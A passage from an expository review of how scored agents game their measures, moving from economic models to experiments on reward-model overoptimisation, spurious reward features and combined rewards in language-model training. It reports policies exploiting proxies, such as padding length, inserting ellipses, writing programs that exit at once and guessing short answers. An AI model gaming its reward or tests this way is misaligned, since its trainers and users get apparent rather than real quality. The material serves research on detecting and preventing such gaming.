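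The fit is best at 0.68, so a slight reduction barely worsens it, but immediately reduces gaming and makes the data more informative. The payer must then avoid refitting. Once writers have adjusted to 0.59, 0.74 would fit the data better, but moving to 0.74 would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik note that a payer in a competitive market may be unable to avoid refitting, because a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage against rivals that use them fully.

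The score should be less sensitive when the base reward is larger. In the example, the best sensitivity satisfies 2b²β³ + β = 1, so it falls from 0.59 at b = 1 to 0.16 at b = 10. The money at stake per point of score is bβ, which rises from 0.59 to 1.6 over the same range and grows roughly with the cube root of b when base rewards are large. The best rule is therefore somewhere between multiplication, where the money at stake would be proportional to b, and an additive bonus, where it would not change. Baker's approach gave the same reduction for every base reward because it concerned wasted effort among people with identical costs, whereas here gaming also makes it harder to tell who is good.

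Frankel and Kartik's result on stakes can fail if quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated. If the worst writers game the most, they catch up with the others and the scores bunch together. A steeper rule can then restore the differences, and the best β may exceed 1. The argument for flattening can also reverse if the payer values the ability to game, as a college might if it thinks that skill at preparing for tests predicts later success. With b = 1 in the example, flattening stops helping once this skill makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college wants to predict.

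### When a response to the score is a real improvement

Frankel and Kartik, like Hardt and colleagues, treat every response to the score as gaming. But a pupil who studies because there is a test is also responding to the score, and the teacher wants that response. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can lead people to choose real work over gaming.

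In their classroom example, a pupil can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. Cheating raises the test score more than study does, and copying raises the homework score more. But if the test and the homework count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Study is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

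If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, no weights would get the pupil to study. The pupil could replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the features induces the desired work unless this kind of substitution is possible, in which case no rule that rewards higher features can, including rules that multiply the features together.

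Multiplying the whole score by a base reward doesn't encourage more real work. If a pupil has a fixed number of hours, doubling every weight doesn't change the best way to spend them. A platform that wants more real work must change the relative weights of the features or add a feature that real work raises and gaming does not. For example, a restaurant can raise its ratings on a review site by buying good reviews, or its visitor count by paying people to check in, but better food raises both.

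The result assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each mark and that pupils know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumption about pupils. Its agents may not fully understand the classifier or the causal links between features, and they aim for a reasonably high probability of passing instead of always raising their score.

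### Creators who choose both quality and clickbait

Real effort and gaming can also depend on each other. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to be recommended by a platform. Quality and clickbait both raise engagement, and clickbait takes less effort, but users like quality and dislike clickbait. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those the user would rather watch than leave. In effect, it multiplies engagement by 1 if the user would stay and by 0 otherwise.

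Because of that factor, a creator who adds clickbait must also add quality to keep the audience. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance for clickbait and clickbait takes resources to produce, items with more clickbait are at least as high in quality as items with less. So a high-quality video may well have a sensational title.

They looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users who had rated the top tweets in their feeds. They measured gaming by how angry a tweet's author seemed, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites. The rank correlation between the two was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The correlation is poor evidence about quality, because a favourite is a form of engagement and anger may attract favourites directly.

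The model also implies that making clickbait more expensive can lower the quality that users see. Suppose two creators compete for a recommendation worth 1, a unit of quality costs 1, and users need one unit of quality to tolerate each unit of clickbait. In equilibrium each creator spends a random amount between 0 and 1, and the winner spends two thirds on average. If clickbait is free, the winner spends all of that on quality, which averages 0.67. If a unit of clickbait costs 0.5, each unit of quality and the clickbait that goes with it cost 1.5 together, so average quality falls to 0.44.

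Higher quality doesn't make these users better off, because creators add clickbait until watching is barely worthwhile. A larger reward would raise both quality and clickbait and still leave users with no net gain. Users can even do worse than with random recommendations. Suppose clickbait is free and users would gain 1 from an item made with no effort. Random recommendations give them that gain, because creators have no reason to add anything, but engagement-based recommendations reduce it to zero. Immorlica and colleagues find cases where engagement-based recommendations are better for users than random ones when users differ in their tolerance for clickbait.

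### How much depends on costs and on knowing the score

Gaming is proportional to the base reward only because its cost is quadratic. If the cost is kgⁿ/n, with n greater than 1, the best choice is

g = (bγ/k)^(1/(n − 1)).

If the cost of gaming rises with its nth power, someone with ten times the base reward games ten times as much at n = 2, about three times as much at n = 3 and a hundred times as much at n = 1.5. If n is very large, everyone games by nearly the same amount. The ratio of gaming to effort stays constant only if both costs have the same power. If effort has a quadratic cost and gaming has n = 1.5, large earners game more relative to their effort as well as in total.

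The shares of one third in Baker's model and the cube root in the example of the flatter score depend on quadratic costs. The examples with the exploit and the machine-written posts don't, and neither do Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem or the finding that clickbait and quality rise together. Frankel and Kartik's main result needs gaming to rise in proportion to the stakes, which follows from quadratic costs, and they consider only linear rules. But they find a similar benefit from flattening in a simple model where people have equal gaming ability but many reach the maximum score.

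Most of these models assume that people know how the score works. Under quadratic costs, a writer who doesn't mind risk and thinks a trick has a 50 per cent chance of working does best by gaming half as much, but that amount is still proportional to the base reward. Learning how the score works is a fixed cost, like the search for an exploit, so secrecy mainly deters small earners from gaming a multiplied score. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy lasts, as do Hardt and colleagues, since outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions.

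Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing the metric could raise quality, because creators would put less effort into working out how to game it. Their argument requires users to judge a video correctly before they watch it. If a misleading title can get users to watch a video before they know what it is like, creators no longer need to match clickbait with quality, and making clickbait easier may lead to more of it.

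## Experiments on training against a single learned reward

The easiest case to test has a constant base reward, so the learned score alone determines the reward. Researchers raise the score by a known amount and measure how the target changes. Using people for this would be expensive because they would have to grade responses from many stages of many training runs, so most of these experiments use another model instead.

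### The gold reward model

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced the design that later experiments followed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of one reward model, which they called the *gold* reward model, as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

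The policy in most runs was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. They used the gold model only to label the comparisons and to grade the results. On their scale, the starting policy has an average score of 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

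One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the top response among 30,000 for this prompt, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of responses grew, while the proxy score kept rising.

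Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the average gold score. Gao and colleagues found that the curves fit

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

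Each peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β,

where the gold score is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold score is β times d. If d is twice its best value, best-of-n has lost its whole gain, while reinforcement learning keeps about 61 per cent of its own, whatever α and β are.

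As an invented example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 10 responses has d = 1.18 and an average gold score of 0.83. The gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 147 responses. It falls to 0.75 with 22,000 responses and returns to zero with 24 million, where the selected response is no better than a random one. Ten responses already bring most of the possible gain, so stopping early would give up little of it here.

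If α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.09, where d is 2.72 and the divergence is 7.4. It falls back to zero at a divergence of about 55.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, and β fell as the proxy grew. One can therefore estimate the peak for a new proxy size before training against it.

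More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped a good deal.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy's flaws noticeably sooner. It started from a better position and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They acknowledge that two sizes are limited evidence.

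The widely used KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. It only made training settle earlier, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It is milder than the failure that Kwa and colleagues prove possible with heavy-tailed rewards.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, though its gold score peaked slightly higher for a given proxy. A divergence limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide for another. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes the two methods look more alike.

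Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because independent normal noise in the proxy would slow that score's rise but not reverse it.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO still involves a learned score, because the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one acts as an implicit reward.

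In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. The policies' win rate rose and then fell as their KL divergence from the reference model grew. With a weak penalty, most policies peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data.

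Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as their formula, so the data confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but not the exact shape of the curve.

Policy size mattered here. The 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimised almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, barely did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because in these methods the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

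Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between A and B, with one win each. DPO's objective requires only that A and B remain equally probable relative to the starting policy. A policy that gives each of them a probability of one half meets this requirement. A policy that always answers C also meets it in the limit, even though no rater has seen C. With real text, nearly every possible response is, like C, missing from the comparisons.

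They also checked whether a policy was better when its implicit reward predicted preferences more accurately. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weak and came entirely from the difference between small and large models. A trainer who picked the most accurate checkpoint could not have been sure it was a good one.

### How the safe budget depends on the number of comparisons

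Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how large a divergence K a trainer should allow when the reward model has learned from M comparisons.

In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. The best of m such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the data limit the gain to roughly σ√(2 log M). The divergence limits it separately, to σ√(2K). Leaving aside how many of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is therefore at most about

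σ√(2 × min(K, log M)).

The trainer should increase K in proportion to log M. A smaller budget doesn't make full use of the comparisons, and a larger one optimizes the proxy further than the data can support. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which doubles the budget but raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger proxies.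 When the researchers drew labels at random, with better responses more likely to win, a third of the labels changed, but the trend remained, with a slightly looser fit.

The experiment supports very slow growth better than it supports the budget rule, because the fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice on K comes from the theory. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the data don't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They selected and reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and used no human labels.

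### What the policy exploits

The scaling curves don't show which features of a response mislead the proxy. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three causes of reward gaming and tests each with Sudoku grids written as strings of digits. The policy was given the beginning of a valid grid and had to complete it, so the rules of Sudoku determined exactly whether it had succeeded. The reward was a model's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

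One cause is noise in the labels. The researchers trained the reward model on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The grids labelled valid included 500 invalid ones that ended in 7, and no other grid ended in 7. The model was right on 99.3 per cent of held-out grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 in a further sample. After reinforcement learning, around 85 per cent of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15 per cent of the grids were valid. A policy that imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time.

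A *natural spurious correlation* can arise even when every label is correct. In another dataset, 99.9 per cent of the invalid grids repeated a digit among the last nine, which a valid grid never does. The reward model was 99.9 per cent accurate on held-out grids. Early in training, most of the policy's grids avoided such repeats and earned an average reward of about 0.98, but 92.8 per cent of them were invalid.

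The same thing happened in translation from Chinese to English. Experts had marked errors in a set of translations, and 98.3 per cent of the ellipses in them were outside any marked error. Pang and colleagues rewarded a translation system for words that a model predicted to be free of error. After this training began, more than three quarters of the system's translations came to contain an ellipsis. Its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 23.1 before the training to at most 21.0. In another run, the system inserted the word "conduct" into sentences where it made no sense.

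The third cause, *covariate shift*, is a difference between the data used to fit the score and the outputs it later grades. When every grid in the training data ended in 1, the reward model wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 ending in other digits. Fewer than a tenth of the trained policy's grids were valid. In a summarising task, no summary in the reward model's data was shorter than seven tokens (words or parts of words). The trained system mostly produced summaries of one or two tokens, which the reward model rated as faithful to the articles.

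Pang and colleagues built the Sudoku datasets to produce these failures, and their systems were small, so the percentages don't indicate how often such failures occur. But they show that a test on held-out data can miss a flaw that then becomes dominant during training. Reward models in larger systems can also favor quite arbitrary patterns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

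Length is the most familiar spurious feature. People comparing answers often prefer the longer one, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimised policies produced very long answers where a short one would have been better. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward. It predicted the reward best for the smallest policy and under the tightest divergence limits, which suggests that a policy with little capacity or little room to change relies on the simplest feature available.

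Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and fell, possibly more steeply than before. Removing one known bias leaves the policy free to exploit others. Pang and colleagues expected the same problem from banning individual words such as "conduct".

### Ensembles

If reward models make different errors, averaging several models should cancel many of them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested such ensembles in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n. Ensembles did better than single models, and they worked best when their members differed in the random seed used for pretraining, the initial training on general text. They worked less well when only the fine-tuning seed differed. None of the ensembles eliminated gaming, because all the members shared some errors.

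A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the error of their average has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five models, the variance falls to 0.2σ² if ρ = 0 but only to 0.6σ² if ρ = 0.5, and adding more models at ρ = 0.5 cannot bring it below 0.5σ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) relates this variance to how much the average score overstates the quality of a response selected from n candidates. If the errors have light tails, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset for the prompt, where v is the variance of a normal distribution that bounds the tails of the average error. With normally distributed errors, five models lower this bound by about 23 per cent compared with one model if ρ = 0.5, and by 55 per cent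 if the errors are independent.

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among the models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose five models all add 0.2 for a confident tone. Their scores are the same as they would be if confident responses really were 0.2 better, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Adding the same amount to every model's score also leaves their disagreement unchanged.

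Detecting an error that all the models in an ensemble share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human grades or a program that checks answers. A single stronger model is a weak substitute, because treating its scores as the truth makes its own random errors look like a shared error in the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They recommend measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a model outside the ensemble.

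### Limits on optimisation and fresh labels

Another approach leaves the score as it is and limits how far the policy can exploit it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Moskovitz and colleagues on constrained optimisation, which confines training to regions where the reward model is reliable. Fu and colleagues did not include that method in their comparison, but they tested two simpler limits with PPO. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate, as did lowering the ceiling on the reward.

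The benefit of the penalty does not necessarily contradict what Gao and colleagues found, because they compared policies at the same divergence, whereas Fu and colleagues compared them over the same amount of training. If a stronger penalty works like stopping early, it helps any run that would otherwise have gone past its peak.

The trainer still has to know where the peak is. Ellipses spread in the translation experiments even though Pang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1. They also point out that staying close to the starting policy preserves its faults.

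Fresh labels can move the peak itself. Suppose that a trainer divides a run of total distance d into k equal stages and refits the reward model to new comparisons before each one. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The gold score is then k times the score for a distance of d/k, which is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single stage is βd log k. Refitting therefore reduces the loss from unfamiliar responses but not the part of the error that α captures, such as noise. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, which must fail for large k because it predicts that the score grows without limit. Pang and colleagues say repeated annotation has worked so far where people can afford enough of it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper substitute, in which the reward model receives the policy's internal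 activations during training and adapts as they change.

### Bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues put most of their effort into reshaping the reward. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score r of the policy's response with the score r₀ of a response from the starting policy, and pays

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀))).

A response that matches the reference gets a reward of 0.5. An advantage of 1 over the reference raises the reward to 0.73 and an advantage of 3 raises it to 0.95, but going from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05. The reward therefore strongly encourages early improvement but gives the policy little incentive to reach extreme scores.

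They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples, separately with PAR, seven other remedies and, for comparison, the raw score. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each policy's responses with the starting policy's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below use the benchmark's length correction, and an unchanged policy would score 50 per cent.

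| Method | Win rate | Average length (starting policy = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score as reward | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Reward model with length separated out (ODIN) | 0.0% | 4.1 |
| Penalty on the reward model in its own training | 0.0% | 2.1 |
| Rewards standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Rewards clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
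| Rewards rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The method designed to remove length bias produced the longest responses, about four times the original length. Clipping failed although it also limits the reward, perhaps because its limits move up with the running average. Simple rescaling did nearly as well as PAR. Averaging the weights of several reward models, which is similar to using an ensemble but takes less compute, also helped considerably.

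These differences are partly due to training stability. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from PAR with GRPO, which has no critic. With a 9-billion-parameter model and raw scores, the win rate fell to zero and eventually the proxy score collapsed too. A policy exploiting a score keeps that score high, so the collapse looks more like a breakdown of training than gaming. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, showed no collapse with either kind of reward.

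PAR also leaves the ranking of responses to a prompt unchanged, because a higher score always gives a higher reward. Best-of-n would therefore pick the same response with or without it. If the reward model scores an apology above a correct answer, the reshaped reward does too, though by a smaller margin when both scores are high. Fu and colleagues report that PAR has little effect on the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage is that the policy stays near its best for longer, so it matters less when training stops. They tested PAR only on dialogue, and they leave open how fast the reward should level off.

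### What a synthetic gold reward can show about human judgement

A gold model makes the target easy to measure and lets the experimenter change one thing at a time. Gao and colleagues could grade the best of 60,000 responses and fit a curve, which would hardly be possible with human raters. Their results are good evidence that a learned score can rise while the rating it was trained to predict falls, and that better proxies delay this.

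It is less certain how large the effect is when people do the rating. A gold model always gives the same response the same score, while people disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. The random labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment reproduce some of this inconsistency but none of the systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that raters may choose a response that only appears to do what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. An experiment that defines the gold score as the truth cannot detect such errors, because it does not measure the difference between what raters approve and what they need.

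The gold model and the proxy may also share errors. Gao and colleagues built both on GPT-3 and warn that correlation between reward models could limit how far their results transfer. If both models overrate confident prose, a policy that becomes more confident raises both scores. This looks like real improvement, so the measured decline is too small. Afrin and Shihab's argument about ensembles also applies here, since comparing two models' scores can't reveal an error they share.

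Using GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 as the judge has a similar weakness, though a judge from a different family may share fewer errors with the proxy. Fu and colleagues checked another judge, GPT-5-nano, by having two of their team compare 200 pairs of responses, each with one response from a policy trained with PAR and one from its reference. The two annotators preferred the policy in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-5-nano preferred it in 68.5 per cent. On individual pairs, each annotator agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75 per cent of the time and with the other annotator 78 per cent of the time. This suggests that the judge's average preferences are reliable for ordinary responses. However, the only trained policies in the sample were trained with PAR, so the results are weak evidence of whether the judge can recognise responses from a policy that has learned to exploit a score.

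The policies in all these training runs were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and advised caution in extending their curves to systems that could.

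## Experiments on adding, multiplying and gating rewards

Trainers often want a language model's answers to be correct but also short, clear or properly formatted. They score each property separately and combine the scores into one reward, for example by adding or multiplying them. The combination rule can determine what the model learns even when every score is accurate, because some scores are much easier to raise than others. The experiments below all used GRPO or a close variant, and GRPO rescales rewards before using them.

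### How GRPO rescales rewards

For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of responses, often eight, and scores them. If response i has reward rᵢ, and the rewards in its group have mean m and standard deviation s, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all rewards in a group are equal, s is zero and the usual implementation sets every advantage to zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

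Suppose the trainer multiplies every reward in the group by the same positive number b. The mean becomes bm and the standard deviation bs, so the advantage is

(brᵢ − bm) / (bs) = (rᵢ − m) / s,

which is the same as before. A base reward shared by all responses to a prompt therefore cancels out. A trainer who gave important prompts a base reward of 10 and the rest a base reward of 1 would change nothing. Writers on a platform are in a different position, because a larger base reward gives them more reason to game the score that multiplies it.

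The rescaling also magnifies small differences. Suppose the reward is correctness (0 or 1) times a learned clarity score, and all eight responses to a prompt are correct. Four have a clarity of 0.80 and four have 0.82. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. They would be the same if four responses were right and four were wrong, even though a difference of 0.02 could easily be an error in the learned score.

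If only four of the eight are correct, two at each level of clarity, the wrong responses have an advantage of −1.00 and the correct ones have 0.98 or 1.02. The difference in clarity changes the advantage by only 0.05 instead of 2. The learned score therefore has most influence on prompts that the policy already answers reliably, and these become more common as training succeeds. If all eight are wrong, every product is zero and clarity has no influence, whereas it would have full influence if the rewards were added.

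A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by s. Small differences then stay small, and a shared base reward matters again.

### An easy reward and a hard one

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) use a small mathematical model to work out when a combined reward leads training away from the main task. The model has two rewards, each 0 or 1. The *primary* reward is for what the trainer mainly wants, such as a correct answer, and the *auxiliary* reward is for something extra, such as brevity.

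The policy can respond to a prompt in three ways. The first earns neither reward. The second, a shortcut, always earns the auxiliary reward and is also correct with probability η. The third, careful work, earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't, it earns only the correctness reward with probability ρ and nothing otherwise. η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably careful work succeeds.

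Let f(primary, auxiliary) be the rule that combines the rewards. Li and colleagues call it *symmetric* if swapping the two rewards never changes the result, as with a plain sum. The shortcut and careful work each earn both rewards with probability η. In the remaining cases, the shortcut earns one reward for certain and careful work earns one only with probability ρ. Under a symmetric rule, the shortcut's expected reward is therefore higher by

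(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)).

For example, suppose η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Careful work is correct 91 per cent of the time and the shortcut 10 per cent. But if the trainer adds the rewards, the shortcut receives an average reward of 1.10, compared with 1.01 for careful work.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then ends up with the shortcut whatever policy it starts from. The proof assumes that the rule is symmetric, never falls when a reward rises, and gives more for one reward than for none, and that η and ρ are both below 1. In one calculation with the values above, the policy starts with a 45 per cent probability of careful work and 5 per cent of the shortcut. Careful work becomes more common at first, but then the shortcut takes over, reaching 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates. With other values this takes a million updates, so the theorem may describe a state that a real training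 run never reaches. The proof also covers only a single prompt and follows the average update, without sampling noise.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the trainer wants. If the trainer really values correctness at w₁ and brevity at w₂, careful work is better when ρw₁ is greater than w₂. If the trainer values the two equally, the shortcut is the right choice.

### What makes a gate different

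Li and colleagues propose *trust-anchored gating*, in which the policy earns auxiliary rewards only when it also earns the primary one. With a primary reward C and one auxiliary reward B, the combined reward is

R = C × (1 + λB) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With several auxiliary rewards, a weighted sum of them replaces λB. The table compares this gate, at λ = 1, with other rules.

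| Rule | Neither | Brief only | Correct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Product or minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product with each factor at least 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the gate, careful work in the example receives an average reward of 0.505 and the shortcut receives 0.10. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then ends up with careful work from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. This holds for every positive λ if ρ > 0 and η < 1.

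Multiplication alone doesn't give this protection. The product in the fourth row treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher total for earning one of them than for earning neither, so the theorem about symmetric rules applies to it. The gate is also a product, but only correctness, not brevity, can bring its total down to zero.

### Tests on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues mainly trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and repeated some of the tests on two Llama models and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. For mathematics, the primary reward was for a matching final answer. The auxiliary reward was for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens or, in separate runs, for a negative final answer, which about 5 per cent of the problems had. For programming, the primary reward was for passing all tests, and the auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds or exiting within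 3 milliseconds. No correct program could exit within 3 milliseconds.

The researchers wrote these auxiliary rewards as synthetic rules for the experiment. A rule that counts tokens has none of the estimation errors that a learned score can have, so the experiments test how the rewards are combined and provide little evidence about those errors.

The table gives Qwen3-4B's results on mathematics problems held out of training. *Pass@4* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

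| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Brevity: correct and short | Negative: pass@4 | Negative: share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
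| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Each reward standardised, then added | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

When the brevity reward was added to the correctness reward, the model stopped solving problems and wrote only a guessed number. Gating the rewards instead kept most of the accuracy and made answers 44 per cent shorter than training on correctness alone did. The starting model's scores are low, probably because its usual solutions did not fit within the 512-token response limit.

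In programming, Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that exit immediately when it was trained on the sum of the rewards. Its pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.593 when trained on correctness alone and 0.585 with the gate. With an auxiliary reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, pass@4 was 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with the gate. The gate reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

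When the largest model was rewarded for the sum of correctness and negative answers, it kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run. Its single-attempt accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone.

The gate did less well on the Llama models when brevity was rewarded. Correctness-only training reached 0.766 accuracy on both models, while the gate reached 0.657 on the smaller model and 0.627 on the larger. The gate had only a slight advantage on the larger model, where the sum and the minimum kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62. These models could often reason within the 128-token limit, so they had less to gain from the shortcut.

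A gate also doesn't discourage short wrong answers, because they get the same reward as long wrong ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, 39 per cent of the responses after gated training were short and wrong. Accuracy on single attempts was 0.282, compared with 0.310 when only correctness was rewarded, and stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ went from 0.25 to 4.

Li and colleagues also tried the sum with a KL penalty on both Qwen models. A weak penalty did not prevent the collapse, and a penalty 100 times stronger prevented nearly all learning.

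### Why the minimum fails

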